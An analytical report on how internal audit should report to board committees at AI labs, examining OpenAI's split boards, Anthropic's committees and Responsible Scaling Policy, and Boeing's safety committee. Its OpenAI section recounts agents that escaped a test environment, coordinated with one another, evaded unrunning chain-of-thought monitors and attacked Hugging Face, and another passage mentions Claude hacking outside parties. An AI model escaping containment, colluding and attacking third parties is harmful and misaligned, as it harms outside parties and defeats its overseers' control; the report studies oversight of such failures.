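Gomez and colleagues are inconsistent when they mention a committee. In their paper, in-house auditors report to the "board or audit committee." The board approves the audit plan or delegates this to a committee, which is "typically" a risk committee. When the plan needs updating during the year, the chief audit executive reviews it with the audit committee. One committee would therefore approve the plan and another would revise it. This is probably a drafting accident and not a recommendation, since the paper never discusses the advantages of either committee.

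### Why governance-level audits make the choice matter

Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit (model, system and governance), which differ in cost and in how long their results stay useful. Model-level audits are expensive, require rare expertise and can delay a release, and their conclusions go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Ordinary security auditors can do much of a system-level audit, such as checking how the lab monitors users and responds to incidents, and the results stay useful for longer.

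Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions and whether they have the right information. They cover board oversight, safety committees, release decisions, the escalation of concerns and the power to override controls. They are the cheapest of the three levels of audit and disrupt engineers the least, because auditors rely mainly on interviews and documents. But they can give false comfort. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit reporting company that kept written risk registers and incident procedures but failed to patch known weaknesses, which attackers exploited in 2017. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend combining the levels.

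For model-level audits, the committee's expertise probably matters most, which favors a safety committee with technical members. Audit committees are more familiar with the issues in system-level audits, and some already oversee cybersecurity.

In a governance-level audit, internal auditors may have to examine the committee they report to. Suppose a safety committee approved a release after receiving an incomplete summary of the test results. The auditors would need the committee's minutes and interviews with its members to establish what the members received, whether they requested the missing results and why they went ahead. If internal audit reports only to that committee, the directors being audited would approve the audit, receive the finding and judge whether management's response was good enough. They could also keep the subject off the audit plan, possibly without any other director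 noticing.

The audit committee is in a better position in this example because it didn't approve the release. That advantage depends on how the board divides its work. Governance-level audits also cover the accuracy of a lab's public disclosures, which the audit committee may have reviewed itself. Where the audit committee oversees AI risk, as at SpaceX, it would receive an audit of its own oversight.

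## OpenAI's audit and safety committees on two different boards

At most companies, an audit committee and a safety committee are groups of directors from the same board, but OpenAI's belong to the boards of two different organizations. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) that develops and sells the models. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, while the Audit and Risk Committee is supposed to be part of the company's.

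This arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business. California's attorney general, who supervises charities with assets in the state, agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) covers both committees, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute over it. Delaware's attorney general also reviewed the restructuring and obtained similar terms.

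### Who sits on which board

The Foundation's board is senior to the company's board because it appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but the two boards have nearly the same members. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring whose report comes from staff at two advocacy groups, found in early September 2026 that every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. Kolter, a machine learning expert from Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee.

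The agreement keeps Kolter, the safety committee's chair, off the company's board but lets him observe all meetings of the board and its committees, which would include the Audit and Risk Committee. He also receives everything that the company's directors regularly receive, plus any other information they get about AI safety or security. He is therefore the main formal link between the two committees. If internal auditors told the audit committee that staff had skipped a safety test, he could be at the meeting. He would have no vote there, and the agreement doesn't give the audit committee's chair a matching right to observe the safety committee. If executives keep a problem from the company's directors, Kolter won't learn of it through these rights either.

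OpenAI also had a year to ensure that at least one more Foundation director was not on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) puts the requirement at two such directors, including the safety committee's chair. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 appears to meet this condition. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined its board and the Safety and Security Committee, and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), and now advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In his government job, he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

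The overlap that the campaign found implies that, until Christiano arrived, every member of the safety committee except Kolter was also a director of the company. To address this, the agreement requires yearly training for directors who serve on both boards. It also requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The Audit and Risk Committee presumably has the same duty, since its members are company directors. This weakens the possible objection that safety findings shouldn't go to an audit committee because it has to put investors first.

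### What the safety committee can do

The Safety and Security Committee has more power than many similar board committees. It oversees the safety and security processes for developing and deploying models, across both the Foundation and the company. A contract between the two is supposed to give the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions in this area. It can require safeguards and stop a release, even if the model's risk is below the thresholds at which OpenAI's own rules would block the release. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before making any material change to these powers.

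The scope of the approval right is unclear. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as a safety or security decision, and has not released the contract.

These powers don't include authority over internal audit. The agreement doesn't expressly let the safety committee approve an audit plan or budget, appoint or dismiss a chief audit executive, or meet that person in private. The committee could probably order an audit as part of its oversight of safety processes, but it would need people to carry out the audit.

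A clause that requires the company to give the Foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, might help. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could use this clause to borrow the company's internal auditors, if it has any, to review a safety control. That would get the safety committee a particular audit but would not protect the auditors, because somebody else would still decide their pay and careers.

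The committee's regular information comes from management, or what the IIA calls the first and second lines. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI promised that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. The committee would also receive reports on technical assessments and post-release monitoring, and talk regularly with the safety and security teams. OpenAI told the technology news site TNW that the research leaders for its cybersecurity, biological and chemical, and AI self-improvement work all report to the company's head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

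### The audit committee and the question of internal audit

The agreement requires only that the company have an Audit and Risk Committee and that all its members be independent directors. It doesn't define the committee's duties or specify whether "risk" includes risks from the models.

David Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs Bank of New York Mellon, joined the company's board in July 2026. Vince will chair the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Two months later, Not For Private Gain could find no public confirmation of the committee's existence or membership, so his appointment as chair is best treated as unconfirmed.

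The campaign also questions the independence of both new directors, because their companies are OpenAI customers large enough to be profiled on its website. The agreement leaves that judgment to OpenAI's board. If OpenAI went public, the ban on fees in Rule 10A-3 would not by itself exclude Vince on this ground, since a customer pays OpenAI rather than receiving fees from it. His background should help him deal with auditors and assess a company's controls, but it doesn't prepare him to judge a dangerous-capability test.

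The agreement, the 2024 statement on the safety committee and the company's 2026 governance framework do not mention an internal audit function, its head or its reporting line. The closest role they mention is the chief compliance officer, which is a second-line role. OpenAI may still have internal auditors, because a private company has no general duty to describe them in such documents. If it does, the Audit and Risk Committee is the obvious committee for them to report to.

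The IIA's Standards would probably also let internal auditors report to the Foundation. The Standards' provision for organizations with several governing bodies fits OpenAI well, because the Foundation and the company each have a board. An internal audit charter could name both boards and record which one holds each power.

Press reports put OpenAI's planned public offering between late 2026 and 2027. Once listed, the company would need an audit committee that meets Rule 10A-3, and the Foundation's safety committee could not serve as that committee. Internal audit could still have a second reporting line to the Foundation, whether the company lists on the NYSE or Nasdaq.

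### What the Frontier Governance Framework sends to each board

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties on severe risks. It is both the framework that California's frontier AI law requires and the public summary of a longer framework under the EU Code. The longer framework could describe an internal audit role that the summary leaves out.

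| Body | Where it sits | Its role in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Receives material updates to the framework "for oversight" |
| Board of OpenAI Ireland Limited | The Irish subsidiary, which provides OpenAI's models in the EU | Receives the same updates and oversees systemic risk for EU purposes |
| Audit and Risk Committee | The company's board | None mentioned |
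| Legal department | Management | Runs the process for updating the framework and considers factors that bear on the yearly assessment |
| Safety Advisory Group | Inside the company | Can propose updates and advises on whether a model's risks are acceptable |

So a third group of directors, in Ireland, has a formal claim to hear about safety failures, at least those that affect Europe. The framework doesn't explain how an audit finding would reach them.

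"For oversight" is also weaker than approval. In 2024 OpenAI said it would build an integrated safety and security framework that the Safety and Security Committee would approve. In the 2026 document, it promises only to present material updates to the committee. These statements may concern different frameworks, since OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which has rules for deciding when a model is safe to develop or release. An auditor would want to know which of the two frameworks the committee approves.

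OpenAI itself carries out the yearly assessment of the Frontier Governance Framework. The document doesn't name the team responsible or require an outside assessor or internal auditors to take part. Whoever does the assessment must consider whether the framework is adequate and whether it needs updating. If they find that the company has not followed its commitments under the EU Code, they must draw up a plan to fix the problem.

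An assessment of this kind is mostly a review of the document. Internal audit would also test whether people did what the document requires, for example by sampling releases and looking for the evidence behind each decision. Another problem is that if the legal department leads the assessment, the people who manage the framework's wording will be judging whether that wording is good enough.

The assessment's results may not reach either board. The framework commits OpenAI to showing directors material updates to its text, but not the assessment or the plan for fixing a breach. If the assessors concluded that the rules were sound but that staff had ignored one of them, the text would need no change, and nothing in the framework would require anyone to tell the Safety and Security Committee. With a functional reporting line from internal audit, the committee would receive the finding whether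 or not the text changed.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been in contact with one another, and about 700 took part in the attack. Not For Private Gain compiled the following chronology from OpenAI's disclosures, an independent investigation and press reports.

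- **May:** The agents had been communicating since May 12. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in May but didn't understand its significance.
- **June 27:** Staff responding to suspicious agent activity linked it to the evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation was not required.
- **July 4:** The agents crashed an internal server, which the company then patched.
- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations.
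- **The weekend of July 11:** The agents attacked Hugging Face.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **July 21:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, having taken about a week to realize it.

Several people at OpenAI therefore knew some of the relevant facts weeks before the attack. One employee later acknowledged that related incidents "have been happening for a while." What the Safety and Security Committee knew is not public. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the investigation, so it was involved afterwards. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures, or whether the committee took part in the decisions to continue and resume testing.

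The committee's normal briefings might well have missed them, because OpenAI promised briefings before major releases and these models were still in testing. The published framework describes an incident response plan under which staff assess a problem's severity, notify "appropriate internal teams," and report to outside authorities where the law requires it. It doesn't mention a board committee at any of these steps.

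Having internal audit report to the committee would not have given early warning of the attack. The post-incident reviews that Gomez and colleagues recommend take six to eight weeks. A review that started on June 27 would have finished between August 8 and August 22, a month or more after the attack. One that started on May 12, the earliest possible date, would have finished between June 23 and July 7, just in time. But nobody would have ordered it, because the team that saw the first signs didn't recognize them as serious.

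A routine audit earlier in the year is a better candidate. OpenAI has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works, did not run on the evaluations involved in the incident. The company had previously stressed the importance of monitoring models it uses internally. Auditors could have found the gap by comparing a list of high-risk evaluations with the records of what the monitors covered, without suspecting an escape or knowing much about how the agents behaved.

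Whether the finding would have changed anything depends on which committee received it. The audit committee might have treated it as a technical weakness to fix by the end of the quarter. The safety committee was more likely to see why unmonitored cyber evaluations were urgent, and it oversees model development as well as release. This is the strongest case for a direct reporting line between internal audit and the safety committee at OpenAI. But it relies on a guess about how two groups of directors would have reacted, and it assumes that the audit plan included the monitoring of evaluations.

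The plan's scope would have mattered too. The Frontier Governance Framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and only in some cases to models in internal use. Auditors who checked compliance with that document alone might never have looked at these evaluations. The Preparedness Framework covers internal use more fully, but Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, despite a promise to review it at least once a year. OpenAI could have reviewed it without changing it, so an auditor would ask for evidence of the review. In August 2026 the company announced that it would revise the framework in light of the incident.

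California sued the Foundation and the company on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warnings before the attack and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also claims that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that every major lab has identified the same challenge, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

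If the figure of 80 is roughly right, directors would struggle to examine every incident, so somebody has to decide which ones they see, and at present management apparently does. Internal auditors could check whether staff had recorded all the incidents, rated their severity consistently and passed on the serious ones. They could also look for patterns that no single incident report would reveal.

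### Part-time directors and two formal delays

Not For Private Gain argues that the Safety and Security Committee lacks the resources to do its job. All its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to run its grants but had not yet appointed a chief executive. In court in 2026, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety."

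Kolter gave a more reassuring account in the same trial, a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a model delay. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not resisted.

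Both accounts can be true. Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee uses its power over releases and that the company complies, though he gave few details about when or why. It also suggests that the directors read what they receive closely enough to notice when something is missing. But the directors know about a release because it comes to them for review, and they can't ask for more data about an incident they have never heard of. Kolter also testified two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so his testimony doesn't show how the committee handles failures during testing.

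The campaign's evidence is also limited, because a lack of public information about staff does not prove that there are none, and the agreement on the company's support for the Foundation is confidential. If the committee does lack staff, the Foundation's board has the right to demand them. It could start with a few people who work only for the committee and follow up on incidents between meetings. They would not replace internal audit, because they could not independently judge how well the committee does its job.

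Christiano adds technical knowledge but not necessarily much time, since he is also a part-time director with a government role. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he describes the committee's role as overseeing risk management. He also writes that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results," but OpenAI's committees don't yet give outsiders much to verify.

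OpenAI could disclose more about the two committees in the report on progress toward its mission that it must publish at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and OpenAI had not yet published it in early September. That month, the Not For Private Gain campaign asked the company to use the report to explain when the safety committee had stepped in, what resources that committee had, how it learned of incidents and who sat on the audit committee. The campaign didn't ask whether OpenAI has internal auditors or whom they report to, although the answer would show whether either committee has an independent source of information inside the company.

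### Whom the embedded assessors answer to

On November 16, 2026, the day of California's lawsuit, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organizations to examine the company's models: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will work with some of OpenAI's internal systems and staff. Altman had promised assessors the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot program appears much more restrictive.

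The assessors' findings have several audiences. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent insights "to the company and to the public" after six weeks of studying OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish what it learns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo plans two public reports on whether models could covertly work against their developers. It is unconfirmed whether any of the four firms reports to the Safety and Security Committee or the Audit and Risk Committee, or can take a dispute with management to either.

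Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, and who have their own quarrel with the company, think these conditions make it easy for OpenAI to hide problems. An internal auditor under the same restrictions would at least know which directors to contact.

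The assessor and OpenAI also agree on the scope at the start of each engagement. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behavior and wanted to examine internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example. The first phase instead covers one large training run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. A chief audit executive who met the same resistance could ask the board to approve the wider scope.

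Mowshowitz's main objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such checks are the core of internal audit's work. OpenAI and Transluce hope to carry out a second assessment in early 2027, which would come closer to such a check because OpenAI intends to share information on how evaluation results affect its release decisions. The Safety and Security Committee takes part in those decisions, so if only the company's executives saw the assessment's full results, they would know more about the committee's performance than the rest of the Foundation's board would.

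## Anthropic's audit committee and its safety and risk committee

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic must therefore have an audit committee that meets Rule 10A-3, but Nasdaq lets it decide whether to have internal auditors and which committee they report to. It has also set up a safety and risk committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Both committees belong to the same board, unlike OpenAI's two committees.

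Ordinary shareholders have little say over who sits on Anthropic's board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes for the remaining directors. Anthropic amended the filing on November 2 but did not substantively change this structure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

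Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asks who gets to say no when the company's commercial interests conflict with its commitment to responsible AI. An internal auditor would ask, more practically, which directors would back a finding that embarrassed the founders.

### Who can sit on the committees

Reuters names two current members of the safety and risk committee: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. It doesn't name the audit committee's members. Rule 10A-3 keeps executives off the audit committee, which excludes chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei and leaves at most five of the seven directors. Nasdaq requires an audit committee of at least three members once a newly listed company's transition period ends, so Anthropic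 could then keep the two committees entirely separate only by putting all three of the other non-executive directors on the audit committee.

Some overlap might be useful. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and then of General Motors, so he could probably serve as the audit committee's financial expert. Narasimhan is a physician who ran drug development at Novartis before he became its chief executive, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Drug companies must give regulators evidence that a product is safe before they can sell it, so his experience is good preparation for questioning a decision to release a model. But neither man has made a career in AI safety, so the committee would need specialist help to judge whether a dangerous-capability test measured the right thing.

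Neither is an executive of Anthropic, but non-executives can still have a financial interest in the company. A company owned by Narasimhan and his wife bought about $10 million of Anthropic's preferred shares, Financial Express reports. His total holding of 176,050 shares was worth about $14.6 million at the offer price of $83. Rule 10A-3 restricts fees and control, so a holding this small wouldn't bar him from the audit committee. From 2027, non-employee directors will also receive $325,000 a year in stock, according to Financial Express. A finding that delayed a major release could therefore cost members of either committee money.

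### How the law divides the work

The law assigns only a few duties, all of them to the audit committee, and the committees' charters divide the rest. The table shows which duties the law assigns and why either committee might be given each of the others.

| Duty | Audit committee's claim | Safety and risk committee's claim | Does the law assign it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| External auditor and disputes over the accounts | Required by Rule 10A-3 | None | Yes, to the audit committee |
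| Complaints about accounting and auditing | Required by Rule 10A-3 | None | Yes, to the audit committee |
| Internal audit | Customary, and needs evidence on financial controls | Needs evidence on safety controls | No |
| Cybersecurity | An attack could disrupt the accounts or require disclosure to investors | An attacker could steal model weights | No |
| Legal compliance | Audit committees often oversee it | Some of the laws concern AI safety | No |
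| Safety framework | Anthropic describes it to investors | The committee's natural subject | No |

The law assigns none of the six duties to both committees, and it leaves four of them to the board. If neither charter assigns one of those four, it stays with the full board, and no smaller group of directors has to follow it up. The committees' names also don't show which committee has which duty. SpaceX's board gave oversight of AI risk to its audit committee, and Anthropic's safety and risk committee might deal with many risks unrelated to models.

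The audit committee will have plenty of financial work. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Its $23.29 billion net loss for the third quarter came mainly from a non-cash charge on convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares), according to The Tech Portal. Both raise difficult accounting and disclosure questions, which the committee must handle while the company adjusts to being public. Any internal auditors will probably also spend much of their first year or two on financial controls. If the audit committee alone sets their plan, safety audits could easily be postponed to the following year.

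Other subjects belong to both committees. In the November amendment, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Rijo explains that crossing this threshold would trigger extra safety rules. The safety and risk committee is better placed to question the technical judgment of whether Anthropic has crossed it. But Anthropic has also told investors how close it may be, so the audit committee has reason to ask what evidence supports the estimate and who checked it. One audit could answer both committees' questions if they agreed on its scope beforehand.

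Anthropic's two safety frameworks create a similar overlap. According to Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page, its Frontier Compliance Framework covers the requirements of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and can go further than the law. Staff who skipped a test might breach either document or both. A board that sent legal breaches to the audit committee and policy breaches to the safety and risk committee would have to classify each finding before sending it on, and management could influence that choice.

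### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes sure that the company carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, the officer and the chief executive decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate for release. If they decided to go ahead, they had to share the decision with the board and the Trust before acting on it.

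The same officer received reports of possible noncompliance, which employees could make anonymously. The officer had to update the board regularly on substantial cases and promptly on any that posed a material risk of catastrophic harm. Reports about the officer's own conduct were to go to one or more directors. This exception matters because an employee who thinks a release broke the rules may be complaining about a decision the officer approved. But it works only if somebody recognizes that the complaint is about the officer, and a report that "the team skipped a test" might not mention who allowed it.

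In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder has the authority to make other executives listen, but Kaplan also has a stake in the company's research succeeding and a share of the vote that elects the directors the Trust doesn't choose. The officer's duties belong in the first and second lines of the IIA's model, and internal audit would need to examine how well the officer handles reports.

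In version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the closest thing to internal audit was a set of compliance reviews. An outside party was to check about once a year whether Anthropic had followed the policy's main procedures, and the company was to do such reviews itself more often. The policy didn't assign the internal reviews to an internal audit team or direct the results to a board committee. These rules are also two years old, and Anthropic has since changed the policy. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July, so an auditor would first have to establish which version applied to a given release.

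Anthropic was slower to explain the reporting channel publicly. In its survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), it referred readers to its transparency pages for its whistleblowing arrangements and said it expected to share more soon. The survey offered "Board/Audit Committee" as a single option, so even a clear answer would not have distinguished the audit committee from the rest of the board.

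SB 53 gives employees a separate route to the directors. Large developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risk report certain dangers and legal violations anonymously, and must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director accused of wrongdoing doesn't receive that report. The law doesn't specify a committee, so Anthropic could send the reports to all its directors and ask one committee to follow up. Internal audit has no formal role in this channel under the law, and had none in the noncompliance process under version 2.0, but it could check whether every report reached the directors on time.

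### Risk Reports and their outside reviewers

Anthropic now explains many of its safety judgments in Risk Reports. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules on how the company prepares these reports, what it may redact from the published versions, how it selects external reviewers, and what access those reviewers get.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each. A fixed rule like that is easy to audit, because the auditor can compare the model's test results with the safeguards in place. Anthropic still uses thresholds, but a Risk Report is an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an auditor can't check an argument just by ticking off requirements. The auditor can still find out whether the report left out unfavorable results, whether staff who disagreed had a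 chance to object, and whether the company released the same model it had assessed.

External reviewers instead judge whether the argument is sound. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, questioned the methodology of one Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Directors reassured by that conclusion could easily forget the criticism. Internal audit could turn the criticism into a finding with an owner and a deadline, then check whether Anthropic had improved the method before the next report. The safety and risk committee is the better recipient of that finding because its members would have to decide whether the flaw mattered enough to change a release decision.

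To rely on the external review, either committee would need the reviewers' full comments. A summary by the team that produced the Risk Report wouldn't be enough, and a redacted public version might leave out details that directors need to question management. It would also help if the committee met directly with the reviewers, as audit committees already do with external auditors.

It also matters whether Anthropic's other statements about safety are accurate. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whose criticisms Mowshowitz relays, objects to a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked outside parties. The company called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later walked the letter back. An audit could establish what staff knew when they drafted the letter and who approved the wording. The safety and risk committee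 would want to know whether the explanation was right, while the audit committee would want to know whether the company reliably checks what it tells the authorities. Calvin also complains that the Frontier Compliance Framework has no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses internally. If he is right, an audit limited to that framework would have much the same gap as one limited to OpenAI's framework.

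### What the Trust adds

The Trust is more financially independent than the board. According to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment as a trustee, the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the Trust also advises the company's leadership on major decisions involving AI risk.

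The Trust's main power is over the board's membership. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly but can replace the directors it elects. If internal auditors found that the safety and risk committee had ignored a serious warning, the Trust could remove Narasimhan, one of those directors, from the board, which no other committee could do.

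The Trust would be a poor choice for the functional reporting line. Its described powers are to elect directors and give advice, but auditors need a body that approves their plan and budget and meets often enough to deal with disputes. The Trust is better suited to receiving findings about the board itself. The internal audit charter could let the chief audit executive contact the Trust's chair if both committees refused to act. This would work better if the auditors also briefed the trustees once or twice a year, because trustees who heard from them only in a crisis would have little basis for deciding whom to believe.

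Mowshowitz makes two criticisms that weaken the case for relying on the Trust. He concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The Trust's members include Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They could judge whether a committee behaved responsibly, but might need outside advice on whether a technical finding was correct.

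The *2026 Public Benefit Report* ends with a commentary from the Trust, and Anthropic (2026) plans to publish a new report every year. The trustees could use the commentary to disclose publicly whether they receive internal audit's safety findings, but a yearly commentary would come too late to stop a particular release.

### What a single board makes easier

Having both committees on one board removes some of the obstacles OpenAI faces. The committees answer to the same directors, so they can share findings without a contract between two organizations. They can hold a joint meeting on the audit plan, and a director who sits on both can point out when a safety finding and a financial finding involve the same executives. If they can't agree on who should lead internal audit, the full board can decide.

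Narasimhan's role as chair of the compensation committee, which oversees executive pay, could also help. If an executive repeatedly missed deadlines for fixing safety findings, Narasimhan could raise it when the committee discussed that person's bonus. Few safety committees have such a direct connection to pay. But he also runs Novartis, and might not have time to follow a complicated audit between meetings.

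A board's chair would normally settle a dispute between two committees, but Anthropic's chair, Daniela Amodei, is also its president. If the safety and risk committee wanted to audit a release decision and the audit committee wanted to spend the money elsewhere, an executive would be choosing between them. Reed Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director, would be a better mediator. Anthropic has also used its controlled company exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating and corporate governance committee. At many companies, that committee recommends which directors serve on the others. If Anthropic's does so too, she has some influence over who oversees safety.

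Taking the dispute to the full board doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose the auditors find that the safety and risk committee approved a release without seeing all the test results. If all seven seats are filled and the committee's two members step aside, five directors remain. Two are the Amodeis, who would need only one more vote for a majority. If they step aside as well, three directors are left to judge the finding. If Liddell also sat on the audit committee, he would have to step aside there too, leaving that committee with one fewer member to judge it.

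In 2024 Anthropic called its board, supported by the Trust and outside partners, the third line of defense, which is the independent check that the IIA assigns to internal audit. Anthropic also said that the board signed off on high-stakes decisions such as releasing new frontier models, and directors who approve a release can't give independent assurance on their own decision.

The two charters would therefore need to specify who approves the safety part of the audit plan, who can dismiss the chief audit executive, whether a finding about one committee goes automatically to the other, and whether the auditors can examine the Responsible Scaling Officer's records without the officer's permission. Dismissal is the most sensitive of these powers, and it is safer with the audit committee because the Amodeis can't join it.

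## Boeing before and after it created a board safety committee

Boeing created its board safety committee in 2019, five years before OpenAI created its own. Lawsuits have since made public much of the information Boeing's directors received. Because Boeing is listed on the New York Stock Exchange, its audit committee must oversee internal audit, even though another committee now oversees safety.

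Boeing's board created a safety committee after two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. Much of the public account of the board's earlier work comes from the Delaware Court of Chancery's 2021 opinion in that suit, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

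That opinion did not establish what happened, because the court was ruling on the directors' motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge accepts the shareholders' specific allegations and draws reasonable inferences in their favor. The shareholders had based their allegations on board minutes and other internal documents, but the directors had not yet presented their full defense. In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors stressed that the court had ruled early and on a partial record. The parties then settled, so the allegations were never tested at trial.

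### An audit committee focused on financial risk

Boeing (2014) made its audit committee responsible for overseeing the financial statements, legal and regulatory compliance, the external auditor, and the performance of internal audit. Aircraft makers are heavily regulated, so the compliance duty could have covered safety. But according to the Delaware Court of Chancery, no committee's charter mentioned aircraft safety.

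The audit committee was also the board's main body for overseeing risk. According to the shareholders, it concentrated on financial risks. It never assessed the safety of the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding in 2019, and never asked management for a presentation on it. The yearly risk report the committee received didn't single out aircraft safety.

Safety was not a regular item on the full board's agenda either, and management had no standing duty to report on it. Boeing's own analysis had found that a pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation could lose the plane, but the directors were never told. The board held its first call about the 2018 crash 25 days afterwards, and attendance was optional.

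The court inferred from the lack of regular safety reporting that the directors had not made a good-faith effort to set up a way to monitor safety. It also let the shareholders argue that the directors had ignored the warning from the first crash, but it dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers.

Boeing therefore had internal auditors and a committee overseeing them throughout the period when its directors allegedly knew little about aircraft safety. The audit committee could have asked for an audit of how the company assessed new flight-control software. But directors who don't discuss safety are unlikely to notice that it is missing from the audit plan. This is a reason to give directors who understand the product a say in the plan, though they could sit on either committee.

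### The legal duty to monitor central risks

The suit relied on the *Caremark* duty, named after a 1996 Delaware decision. Directors can breach it by failing to set up any system for reporting problems to the board, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Shareholders must show bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness.

In June 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court applied the duty to product safety in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received worrying inspection results that never reached the directors. Blue Bell argued that it complied with food regulations, but the court said this didn't show the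 board itself was monitoring safety. The 2021 Boeing opinion followed the same reasoning.

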